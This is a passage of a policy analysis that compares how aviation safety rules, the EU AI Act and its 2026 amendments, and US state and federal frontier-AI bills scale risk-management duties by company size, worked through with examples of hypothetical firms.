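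The exceptions answer the logical objection only for a firm of one. Adams mentioned that a single-person operator may have an office assistant who tracks flights. An inspector might decide that this assistant directly supports safe operation, and then all 13 provisions would apply. It is hard to see why one part-time helper should create a need for a confidential reporting system, a disciplinary policy and two years of communication records. A second tier of relief for firms of two to four people would have been more consistent, and the international guide for small organisations already offered a model for such a tier.

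The FAA also considered fully exempting charter firms that use only one pilot-in-command, which made up 548 of the 1,848 Part 135 operators. The agency had identified one accident among such firms that an SMS might have helped to prevent. It rejected the exemption, largely because of its principle of equal protection for passengers.

### The startups' version

The ten-person CV-sorting company could make a similar objection to the EU's AI Act. Article 17 requires it to set out the responsibilities of management and other staff. If one engineer collects the data, trains the model and tests it, the company can easily document that this engineer holds most of the responsibilities, but it won't have the independent check that separate roles provide in a larger company. The objection is weaker against the Act than against Part 5, though, because more of the Act's duties concern the product. One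 person can, for example, measure whether the software ranks women below equally qualified men.

Keeping paperwork current is harder for a startup than for an air tour company, which may fly the same helicopters over the same canyon for years, while a software team may change its product every month. The AI Act requires providers to keep their technical documentation up to date, so a small team can spend much of its time describing versions it is about to replace. A change doesn't trigger a new assessment if the provider planned it and covered it in the original one. This exception helps with routine retraining, but not when a startup switches to another company's model or starts selling to a different kind of customer.

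The EU also set a date for its high-risk duties before the standards explaining them existed, which gave startups a complaint that charter operators did not have. Airlines had worked under Part 5 for years before the FAA extended it to small firms. A multinational can pay lawyers to work out what an adequate quality management system (QMS) looks like, but a ten-person company has to guess or wait. In the summer of 2025, executives of European companies, including the French AI developer Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause, and the EU later postponed the duties.

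The best-known startup campaign was against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the most expensive AI models. Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies, organised a letter of opposition signed by more than a hundred AI startups. The signatories argued that responsibility for misuse should lie with the people who misuse a model, since developers can't foresee every application. They also objected that requiring developers to be able to shut down their models would in practice ban open-source AI. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also campaigned against the bill. Both investors stood to gain if their companies avoided regulation, and Andreessen Horowitz had also invested in Mistral, which trains large models.

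Few of the startups that signed would have had any duties under the bill, because it applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, as its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, replied. The startups' better argument was that the bill would harm them indirectly. Many of them built their products on models that larger companies released for free, and they feared that those companies would stop releasing them. This is a serious concern, but it is about losing a supplier, whereas NBAA's members complained of duties they would have to carry out themselves. Exempting small firms could not have addressed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, but part of his reasoning gives small developers little reassurance. He objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous.

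### Where the comparison with aviation breaks down

A startup and a small charter firm have similar complaints about separated roles and paperwork. The shortage of qualified assessors also affects both, but at different stages. A charter firm that already has its certificate can keep flying on its own declaration and meet the inspector later. The CV-sorting company will also normally assess its own product before selling it. But a startup whose AI is part of a medical device often needs a certificate from an outside body first, and if that body has a long queue, the startup can't sell the device in the meantime.

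Adams's argument about incentives doesn't apply to small AI developers. He is on board when his aircraft flies into bad weather, but the founders of the CV company will probably never have their own applications sorted by their software. They may lose customers if the software is unfair, but the applicants it rejects are not their customers. Small AI developers therefore have less of the natural caution that might make a formal system unnecessary.

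Small aviation operators and small AI developers differ most in how many people they can harm. NBAA pointed to a maintenance rule that places fewer requirements on aircraft certificated for nine or fewer passengers than on larger ones, and suggested scaling SMS duties in a similar way. Software has no equivalent of a seat count on which to base such a scale. A lone pilot who flies five passengers on each of four flights a day, 200 days a year, would carry 4,000 passengers a year. If the ten-person company sells its CV tool to 300 employers, each with 500 applicants a year, it ranks 150,000 people a year. With a few large customers it could rank millions, although an unfair rejection is a much smaller harm than a fatal crash.

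## The EU approach: the same duties, lighter for smaller companies

Under the EU's AI Act, whether a provider has risk-management duties depends on the purpose of its system. The provider's size affects only how much paperwork, official help and leniency it can expect. Legislators wrote most of the relief for smaller companies into the original Act in 2024 and widened it in July 2026.

### The relief in the original Act

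Article 17(2) lets providers scale their quality management system (QMS) to their size, but the system must still cover every required subject. The European Commission's *Article 17* lists 13, including a strategy for complying with the law, record-keeping and resource management. The original wording, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, already gave this flexibility to providers of every size.

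The *Quality management system guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, suggests dividing quality management work among legal specialists, designers, testers, a chief data officer, a quality manager, a data protection officer, a compliance team and human resources. Few small companies have all of these, so AESIA lets them combine roles. Product managers can be responsible for design quality, and whoever is in charge of the AI system can handle both data and risk management. But AESIA recommends that providers of any size keep a system's testers separate from its designers and developers. A ten-person company can probably do this by having engineers test each other's work, but a company with one engineer would have to pay someone from outside.

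Article 63 went further for the smallest companies, letting microenterprises meet "certain elements" of the QMS in a simplified manner. In the Act's preamble, legislators described the QMS as "one of the most costly obligations". They left the Commission to decide which elements could be simpler, and set no deadline for its guidelines. The ten-person CV-sorting company did not qualify because it had one employee too many.

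The relief in Article 63 also excluded any company with a partner or linked enterprise, however small that enterprise was. If a four-person firm bought 30% of a five-person AI company, the AI company would still be a microenterprise but would lose the simplified QMS because it now had a partner enterprise.

Article 11 requires providers to prepare technical documentation showing that their systems comply. SMEs can provide the required information in a simplified manner, on a form that the Commission must produce. Notified bodies, the organisations that certify products under EU law, must accept this form, so a small company doesn't have to write a longer version for certification. The company must still cover every item on the Act's list, so how much work it saves depends on the form.

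The European Commission's *Article 62* requires national governments to give SMEs with an office or branch in the EU priority access to regulatory sandboxes. Governments must also run training for small companies, answer their questions and help them take part in writing standards. Smaller providers should pay lower fees for outside assessment, which would help a startup that needs a certificate for a medical device but wouldn't shorten the wait for assessment.

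Article 99(6) lowers the maximum fines for SMEs. The Act sets each maximum both as a sum of money and as a percentage of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies to a large company and the lower one to an SME. The Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*, published by a non-profit organisation that works on AI risk, gives the three levels:

| Infringement | Sum of money | Share of turnover |
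| --- | --- | --- |
| Using or selling a prohibited kind of AI | €35 million | 7% |
| Breaching most other duties, including those of providers | €15 million | 3% |
| Giving authorities false or misleading information | €7.5 million | 1% |

If the CV-sorting company has an annual turnover of €1.5 million, the maximum fine for having no risk-management process is €45,000, or 3% of turnover. Without Article 99(6), the maximum would be €15 million, ten times its annual turnover. Read literally, the rule prevents authorities from fining a startup that had no turnover in the previous year, because the 3% cap would be zero. They could still issue warnings or use other non-monetary measures.

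### The duties that do not shrink

None of this relief reduces the risk-management duties in the European Commission's *Article 9*. A provider must consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use, and reassess the risks when data come in after release. The remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be acceptable. The provider must also test the system before release against measures and thresholds that it has set in advance.

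For the CV-sorting company, this means deciding before the test how large a difference it will tolerate between the scores of equally qualified men and women. It also means considering easily predictable misuse, such as a recruiter rejecting everyone outside the top 20 without reading their CVs. The company must also consider whether the tool could particularly harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

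Article 9 has some flexibility, but it depends on the product rather than the size of the company. Providers only have to address risks that they can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information for users. A company can argue that a fault in the hiring process is outside its control, but having few employees doesn't excuse it from looking for faults in its own software.

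According to the second paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 63*, a company that uses the simplified QMS must still comply with the rules on data quality, technical documentation, automatic logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. It must also monitor the system after release and report serious incidents.

It is unclear how far a small company can simplify the Article 9 process, which is also one of the 13 subjects of the QMS that providers may scale to their size. The most natural reading is that a small company can organise the process more simply, perhaps with one person and a spreadsheet, but must control the risks equally well. The FAA took a similar position with its imaginary air tour company, which could use a notebook but still had to analyse the power line. Unlike the FAA, EU legislators did not list clauses that a one-person business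 can ignore.

### How the pressure for simplification built

Complaints about the AI Act became part of a wider argument about Europe's economy. In September 2024, a month after the Act entered into force, former European Central Bank president Mario Draghi published a report on EU competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He argued that EU regulation was holding back technology companies and burdened small ones most. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Small and mid cap companies European Parliament new measures to boost growth* reports that Draghi's report and another by former Italian prime minister Enrico Letta also recommended support for small and mid-cap companies.

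Large companies also pressed for change. Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, which are among Europe's largest companies, joined Mistral in signing the July 2025 letter that asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause. In September, Draghi called for a pause on the high-risk rules.

By November 2025 the Commission had changed its position. According to a document from the Council of the EU, it proposed to start the high-risk duties only once standards or other support tools were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible start dates. It also proposed to give small mid-caps the relief that SMEs already had.

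The second idea caused little dispute. A legal note on Mondaq, written as negotiations began, said that all the institutions supported simpler documents, a proportionate quality management system and lower fines for small mid-caps. They disagreed more on other points, such as how much AI training companies should have to give their staff.

The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records the final stages of the legislation. Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026. Its negotiators had reached a provisional agreement with the Council by 13 May, and Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

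The legislators replaced the Commission's flexible start for the duties with fixed dates. This helps small companies plan their spending and hire help in time. But if the Commission's guidance is late again, they will have to meet the duties without it.

### What the 2026 regulation changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave small mid-caps only some of the relief that SMEs already had. SMEs gained less because they already had most of the relief. Their main gain was wider access to the simplified quality management system.

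| Relief | SMEs | Small mid-caps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QMS in proportion to size, Article 17(2) | Already had it | Already had it, now named in the text |
| Simplified QMS, Article 63 | New for small and medium-sized companies, if they have no partner or linked enterprises | No |
| Simplified technical documentation, Article 11 | Already had it | New |
| Priority in national sandboxes, Article 62 | Already had it | No |
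| Lower assessment fees, Article 62 | Already had it | No |
| Priority in a sandbox run by the EU's AI Office, Article 57 | New | New |
| Lower maximum fines, Article 99 | Already had it | New, except for prohibited practices |

The ten-person CV-sorting company can now use the simplified QMS. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* attributes this change to a concern that startups just above the microenterprise limit would face a heavy burden from their first day and might launch elsewhere. The Commission still has to write the guidelines on which elements can be simpler, and the regulation again sets no deadline for them. Until they appear, the company won't know what it may leave out.

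The new sandbox is of limited use because the AI Office doesn't have to set it up, and it would cover only the systems that the office itself supervises. These are mainly systems built on a general-purpose AI model from the same provider or corporate group, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. A startup that builds its hiring tool on another company's model would normally have to apply to a national sandbox. Governments now have until 2 August 2027 to open those, a year longer than before, so a national sandbox may open only four months before the duties for hiring tools begin.

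The change with the largest effect was a delay that applies to companies of every size. For the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, the duties now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, a delay of one year.

The delay also exempts more products. A system already on the market when the duties begin comes under them only if its design changes significantly. This exception was in the original Act, but the later start gives companies another 16 months to launch hiring tools that qualify for it. Once a company has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling others of the same type and model without extra obligations, as long as the design stays the same. Providers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030,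 even if the design hasn't changed.

Two other changes apply to companies of all sizes but may help small ones most. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than ensure that it is sufficient, and the Commission must publish practical examples. Providers of high-risk systems could already use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, to find and correct bias, subject to strict conditions. Legislators also extended this permission to the providers' customers, so an employer could check how a CV-sorting tool treats its own applicants.

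If the separate package with a 1,000-employee limit for small mid-caps becomes law, it will cover the EU's rules on share prospectuses, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Parliament announces agreement on simplified rules for small mid-cap companies* (2026). A company with 800 employees could then count as a small mid-cap under the prospectus rules but as a large company under the EU's AI rules, for example when it sells an AI hiring tool.

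### A hiring-tool maker with 300 employees

Suppose an independent company with 300 employees, a turnover of €60 million and a balance sheet total of €40 million sells a tool that ranks job applicants for employers across the EU. It was too big to be an SME, and the original Act had no other class for smaller companies, so it fell under the same rules as a multinational. From 2 August 2026 it would have needed a risk-management process, a quality management system and full technical documentation. The maximum fine for a breach was €15 million, a quarter of its turnover.

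After the amendment, the company counts as a small mid-cap. It can use the Commission's simplified form for its documentation, and its maximum fine for the same breach falls to 3% of its turnover, which is €1.8 million. It has until 2 December 2027 to comply. Its Article 9 duties do not change.

Its QMS duties have hardly changed either. The company can build its system in proportion to its size, as it already could in 2024, but it can't use the simplified QMS. If it had 240 employees and the same finances, it would be an SME because its balance sheet is under €43 million. It could then use the simplified QMS and get priority in a national sandbox. The new class therefore reduces the difference in treatment at 250 employees but doesn't remove it.

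The maximum fine for prohibited practices stays at €35 million. The Act bans most systems that infer emotions in the workplace, so a feature that scored applicants' moods in video interviews could still bring a fine of more than half the company's turnover. An SME with the same turnover would face at most €4.2 million.

The company's greatest saving might come from the exception for products already on sale. If it launches its tool before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design, it may never have to meet the high-risk duties for that version. Software companies rarely leave a product unchanged for long, and they may disagree with authorities about which changes are significant. But the exception gives the company a reason to delay a major redesign, even one that would make the ranking fairer.

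For applicants, the delay matters more than the shorter form. If the tool ranks a million people a year, it will rank about 1.3 million during the extra 16 months without the protection of the high-risk rules. Anti-discrimination laws and EU data protection rules still apply, but an applicant who suspects unfair treatment will find it harder to prove without the records the Act would have required.

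### The small-business verdict

ACT (2026), a trade association for small technology companies, welcomed the amendment but thought it left the main problem unsolved, because a later deadline doesn't reduce what a company must eventually spend. It cited Commission estimates that put the cost at hundreds of thousands of euros for one high-risk product. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple supplied more than half of ACT's funding, so the association doesn't speak only for small firms.

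This is largely right, but the delay may save companies some money because they no longer have to comply before the QMS standard is finished. According to CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, once the EU cites that standard in its Official Journal, authorities must presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers.

ACT also wanted templates and practical tools, and said that legislators had mostly changed the legal text instead. The regulation provides for some help, including a template for the plan providers must write for monitoring their systems after release. But the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish it, three months before the duties start for hiring tools. A large company can draft its own plan and adjust it later, but a ten-person company will probably wait for the template and then have to hurry.

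Providers of general-purpose AI models got no similar relief. Their duties have applied since August 2025, and ACT complained that its members who build "on or with" such models got no relief either. Most of those members don't train the models, so many of the duties fall on their suppliers. ACT also worried that too few notified bodies would be ready to assess products. Legislators simplified the approval procedure for these bodies, but they can't make more organisations apply.

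ACT overstates some of the gains for small mid-caps. It lists a quality management system scaled to company size as a gain, although Article 17(2) already covered these companies. It also mentions priority access to sandboxes without explaining that small mid-caps don't get priority in the national ones.

### The civil-society verdict

Other critics thought that legislators had gone too far in loosening the rules. In November 2025, shortly before the Commission published its proposal, 127 organisations, including Amnesty International and European Digital Rights, signed a joint statement in which they called the planned changes to EU digital law the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. Their criticism covered data protection and privacy as well as the AI Act, and was not mainly about company size.

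A provider can decide that its system is not high-risk even though it is used in a listed field such as hiring, but must then record this in a public EU database. The Commission proposed removing this requirement. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities, who supported simplification in general, warned that this would weaken accountability and tempt providers to claim the exception too readily. Parliament and the Council kept the requirement and only shortened the form, so a small company that wrongly decides its hiring tool is not high-risk will still have to register that decision publicly.

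The critics' case is strongest against the delay, but they lost on it. Legislators justified the later dates by citing missing standards and unprepared national authorities. Those problems were real, but the people assessed by hiring and credit-scoring systems did not cause them, and they will wait longer for protection, whatever the size of the company involved.

The argument about size itself is more evenly balanced. In the regulation's preamble, the legislators justify relief for small mid-caps by their fast growth, innovation and administrative burden, but don't suggest that their systems are less dangerous. A hiring tool from a company with 300 employees can reject as many people as one from a company with 3,000, so the critics are right that the relief isn't based on risk. The defenders' best answer is that the relief barely affects the product. A shorter form doesn't change how the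 tool ranks applicants, and the company must still test the tool, control the risks, keep logs and report serious incidents.

That answer is weaker for fines, because they affect whether a company does the work at all. If the hiring-tool maker thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, a maximum fine of €1.8 million means an expected fine of at most €180,000, and by ACT's figures compliance could cost more than that. Under the old maximum of €15 million, the expected fine could have been as high as €1.5 million. In practice the difference is probably smaller, because authorities already had to consider a company's size and turnover when setting a fine, and would rarely have taken a quarter of its annual turnover. Authorities can also order a company to withdraw its product, which a firm with only one product would fear more than either fine.

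## The US state approach: full duties only for the largest developers

The frontier AI laws of California and New York apply only to companies that train exceptionally large general-purpose models, and most of the duties apply only if the company also earns more than $500 million a year. The ten-person CV-sorting company that needs a quality management system (QMS) in the EU therefore has no duties under either law, and neither does the hiring-tool maker with 300 employees.

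The two states' laws also target a different kind of harm. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. It leaves harms such as unfair hiring tools to other laws.

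### Why start with the largest developers

The first model that can help a novice build a biological weapon, if there ever is one, will probably be among the most expensive in the world. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*, an analysis from a Georgetown University research centre, says that training compute is strongly correlated with capability for a given type of model. The most compute-intensive models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a rule for those models leaves out smaller developers. Regulators who watch a handful of companies should therefore see a new danger before anyone else can afford to reproduce it. This argument covers only which developers reach a capability first, so it does not rule out smaller ones reaching it a year later.

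The largest developers can also afford the work. Caputo (2025) describes the appeal of placing the burden on the big companies best able to bear it, though he doubts that compute will remain a good way to identify them. A laboratory that spends $1 billion a year on research could employ 20 risk specialists at $500,000 each for 1% of that budget. It also has enough staff to separate roles that one person has to fill at a one-pilot charter firm, so a confidential reporting system makes sense there.

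Startups can work without the full duties. The FAA's equal-protection argument against exempting small charter firms is weaker for AI, as long as small developers can't build a model capable of causing a catastrophe.

### Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), states this position most fully. A law can apply based on a model's properties, such as its training compute, on how people use it, as with hiring tools in the EU, or on the company that develops it. The paper recommends the company, or "entity", as the main trigger for rules on frontier AI. Its sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative. The paper counts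 five to ten American firms at the frontier.

Its main argument is that many of the dangers don't come from any single model, so a rule that covers only the properties of individual models would miss them. A company might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might also own a highly capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has such knowledge, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone.

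Ball and Ramakrishnan compare drugs with banking. American law approves drugs one at a time, because a drugmaker's actions don't normally make a drug riskier after it leaves the factory. But a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, so the law supervises the bank itself. An AI developer is more like a bank, because it keeps changing its models and the safeguards around them. Aviation regulators reached a similar conclusion when they added safety management systems (SMSs), which cover a whole organisation, to their rules for aircraft and pilots.

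Regulating the company also avoids some disputes about definitions. If developers must publish a safety report for each new model, someone has to decide how much a model can change before it counts as new. Under the Carnegie proposal, a covered company could instead report at regular intervals on everything it is training, storing or running, and file separate reports on major decisions in between.

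The paper sharply criticizes rules based on use, citing a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk management plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affects people's access to jobs and services. On the paper's reading, a company that advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed both documents, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. A court could well have rejected that reading as absurd, as the paper partly acknowledges. The paper's own proposal is also no substitute for the EU's high-risk rules, because it excludes narrow systems such as those that process insurance claims, and it would not help a rejected job applicant.

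A company could try to stay under a spending threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and that the split would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. They take more seriously the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers far below any spending threshold, and admit they have no very good answer to it.

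### SB 1047: compute and cost

California's first attempt, the vetoed SB 1047, based its duties on the model. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, about 17 times as many as a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would take. Critics pointed out that such a training run would get cheaper every year until ordinary companies could afford it. Legislators then added a second condition, that the computing must cost more than $100 million.

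Because a run must meet both conditions, falling computing prices can take it outside the law. Suppose 10²⁶ operations cost exactly $100 million when the law starts, and the price of computing later halves. The same run then costs $50 million and is no longer covered. A developer would have to perform twice as many operations before it had any duties. The cost condition keeps falling prices from bringing small developers under the law, but it also exempts models as capable as those the law once covered.

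The final text of SB 1047 had a separate test for fine-tuning, or training an existing model further for a new purpose. A company that fine-tuned a covered model would have become a developer with its own duties only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. A startup that spent $2 million adapting someone else's large model to legal work would not have taken on those duties.

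Developers above these lines would have had to write a safety plan and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The bill had no test of company size, so a new firm with no revenue and one very expensive model would have had the same duties as Google. The bill also gave duties to computing providers and auditors, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out.

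### SB 53: a light tier and a heavy one

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Legislators kept the earlier bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but dropped its cost condition. Any company that has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" also has annual gross revenue above $500 million, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. Affiliates' revenue counts too, so a large corporation can't avoid the duties of a large frontier developer by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary. The test for an affiliate is control, whereas in the EU another company's 25% stake can be enough to change a firm's class.

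| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report published with each new frontier model | Yes, on matters such as its intended uses and restrictions | Yes, with a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessment |
| Critical safety incidents | Must report them to the state | Must report them to the state |
| Whistleblowers | Must not retaliate | Must not retaliate, and must provide an anonymous internal channel |
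| Frontier AI framework | No | Must publish it, follow it and review it yearly |
| Risks from the company's own use of its models | No | Must send the state regular summaries of its assessments |
| Civil penalty | None under the Act's penalty clause | Up to $1 million per violation |

The frontier AI framework is the part of SB 53 that amounts to a risk-management mandate. In it, a company explains how it decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what it does about the danger and who is responsible. Only large frontier developers need one. A company with little revenue that trains a huge model on investors' money must describe the model publicly and report serious incidents, but SB 53 does not require it to run a continuing process for controlling risk.

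California requires the anonymous reporting channel only at companies whose revenue suggests a large staff, while the FAA requires confidential reporting even at a charter firm of two or three people.

### New York's move from cost to revenue

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, only after legislators agreed to amend it. In a memorandum reported in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March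 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The amended RAISE Act uses the same two tiers and $500 million revenue threshold as California's law. Large frontier developers must publish a framework and follow it. Legislators also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

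The change from cost to revenue matters most to well-funded young companies. Suppose a laboratory has raised $2 billion, spends $300 million of it on one training run and earns $40 million a year. The original Act would have imposed the full duties on it, but the amended Act puts it in the lighter tier, where it may stay until its revenue grows substantially. Revenue is a fair measure of whether a company can pay for compliance out of its earnings, but this laboratory could easily pay out of its capital, and its model may be as powerful as those of its larger rivals.

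New York's law still differs from California's. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days, or 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) explains that New York has also given rulemaking power to a new office in its financial services department. The office may eventually require much more detail than the statute does.

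### Colorado's exemption for small users

Colorado's 2024 AI Act took a different approach, closer to the EU's. It aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination by placing duties on developers of AI systems that help make important decisions, such as whom to hire, and on "deployers", the organisations that use those systems.

As enacted, the law excused deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from running a risk-management programme, carrying out impact assessments and publishing a statement about their high-risk systems. The exemption applied only if the deployer didn't train the system on its own data, used it for the purposes the developer had disclosed, and passed on any impact assessment the developer had written. Exempt deployers still had to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination, and to tell people when they used AI to make a decision about them.

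A dental practice with 12 employees could therefore have bought the CV-sorting tool and used it without a risk-management programme. The ten-person company that made the tool would still have had duties, because the exemption was only for deployers. California and New York, by contrast, place no duties on users and exempt almost every developer. Colorado's choice makes sense for hiring software, because the maker can test for bias, while a dental practice with two vacancies a year can't.

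Colorado legislators postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026, the date given by the law firm Alston & Bird. The federal government has also opposed such laws. President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

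### The federal proposals of 2026

Members of Congress spent much of 2026 on bills that would turn the state approach into national law while overriding the states. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Trahan drew considerable criticism for this, Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call. In July, the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act.

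The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out three tiers of frontier developer. All of them would have to publish reports on their models and report critical safety incidents. Large developers would also need a published framework, a yearly independent audit and an entry in a federal register. Very large developers would have to hire a government-licensed verification organisation to judge continuously whether their precautions are adequate.

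The measure for the upper tiers, which is close to the one in the Carnegie paper, counts both spending on AI development and revenue over the previous three years. The three-year revenue threshold is $50 million for a large developer, far below California's $500 million a year, and $5 billion for a very large one, well above California's. The laboratory with $40 million a year in revenue would earn $120 million in three years. If it spent $1 billion on AI development over the same period, it would be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act but not under either state law. A laboratory with no product and almost no revenue would stay in the lowest tier, however much it spent.

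Anthropic circulated a rival draft, which *Politico* published in October. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes two tiers with a revenue test of $500 million. The tiers begin at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. Outside evaluators would grade the most powerful models every 180 days, and one federal court in Washington could suspend a model for an initial 45 days.

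| Law or bill | Who has any duties | Who has the full duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing, with a lower line for fine-tuning | The same developers |
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act as amended | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act, middle tier | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Most duties: over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending |
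| FRONTIER Act, top tier | As above | All duties: over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
| Anthropic's draft | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations | A revenue test of $500 million |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how fast AI can be used to improve itself, and control over the general pace of development. Under one proposal, companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. The legislation concerns frontier AI, so the duties would fall on the few companies building the most advanced models. Lawfare reports that Amodei has previously defended exempting smaller companies and pointed to the $500 million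 threshold in SB 53 and the RAISE Act as a way to do it, and that startups contest the claim.

None of this was close to becoming law in the autumn. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. In *Washington's AI paralysis*, Basu (2026) considered agreement on federal rules almost unimaginable that year.

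The FRONTIER Act would use pre-emption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. States could no longer impose new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The sponsors aimed this at the laws of California, New York and Illinois, but the ban would seem to protect developers below the federal thresholds from state duties as well. If a company with a model just under 10²⁶ operations turned out to be dangerous, California couldn't respond with its own reporting law. States could still regulate how people use AI, so rules for employers like those in Colorado's Act would probably survive.

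The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also directs a new Commerce Department official to review its thresholds at least every two years, but allows the official only to raise them. This gives startups some certainty that the rules won't be extended to companies their size, but it means only Congress could lower the thresholds if cheaper models became dangerous.

### The regulatory-capture charge

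On 2 December 2026, VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) reported that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called for strict limits on frontier AI on the same day. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", a term for an industry gaining control of its regulator or getting rules written for its own benefit, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also raised the suspicion that the companies want rules to secure their position and keep out competitors.

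Regulation usually benefits incumbents because a fixed cost that they barely notice can ruin a newcomer. If every AI developer needed a licence, a large company would hire more lawyers, but a startup might close. A high threshold avoids much of this problem. A startup with no duties has no compliance costs, and an audit is unlikely to stop a company that has already spent $1 billion on development.

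The threshold is less help to a developer that has just crossed it, which is also more likely than smaller ones to challenge the largest companies. If the full duties cost $10 million a year regardless of company size, they would take up 2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.02% for one that earns $50 billion. The third tier in the FRONTIER Act reduces this problem, because continuous outside assessment, probably the most expensive duty, begins only at $10 billion in spending.

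Large companies could benefit in other ways from rules that apply only to them. They have the most experience of testing frontier models, so regulators may adopt their practices as the standard. A challenger with different methods would then have to change them. Another Lawfare article reports that the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory body for AI, whose rules would bind every frontier developer. Critics of such bodies fear that the industry would control them. A shortage of qualified evaluators would also favour the companies that could book them first.

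Amodei's waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest. Making every frontier company wait 90 days between models would help the leader stay ahead of its closest rivals, but a laboratory below the threshold could keep working during those 90 days and catch up. A higher threshold would exempt more laboratories, making the rule worse for the companies that asked for it.

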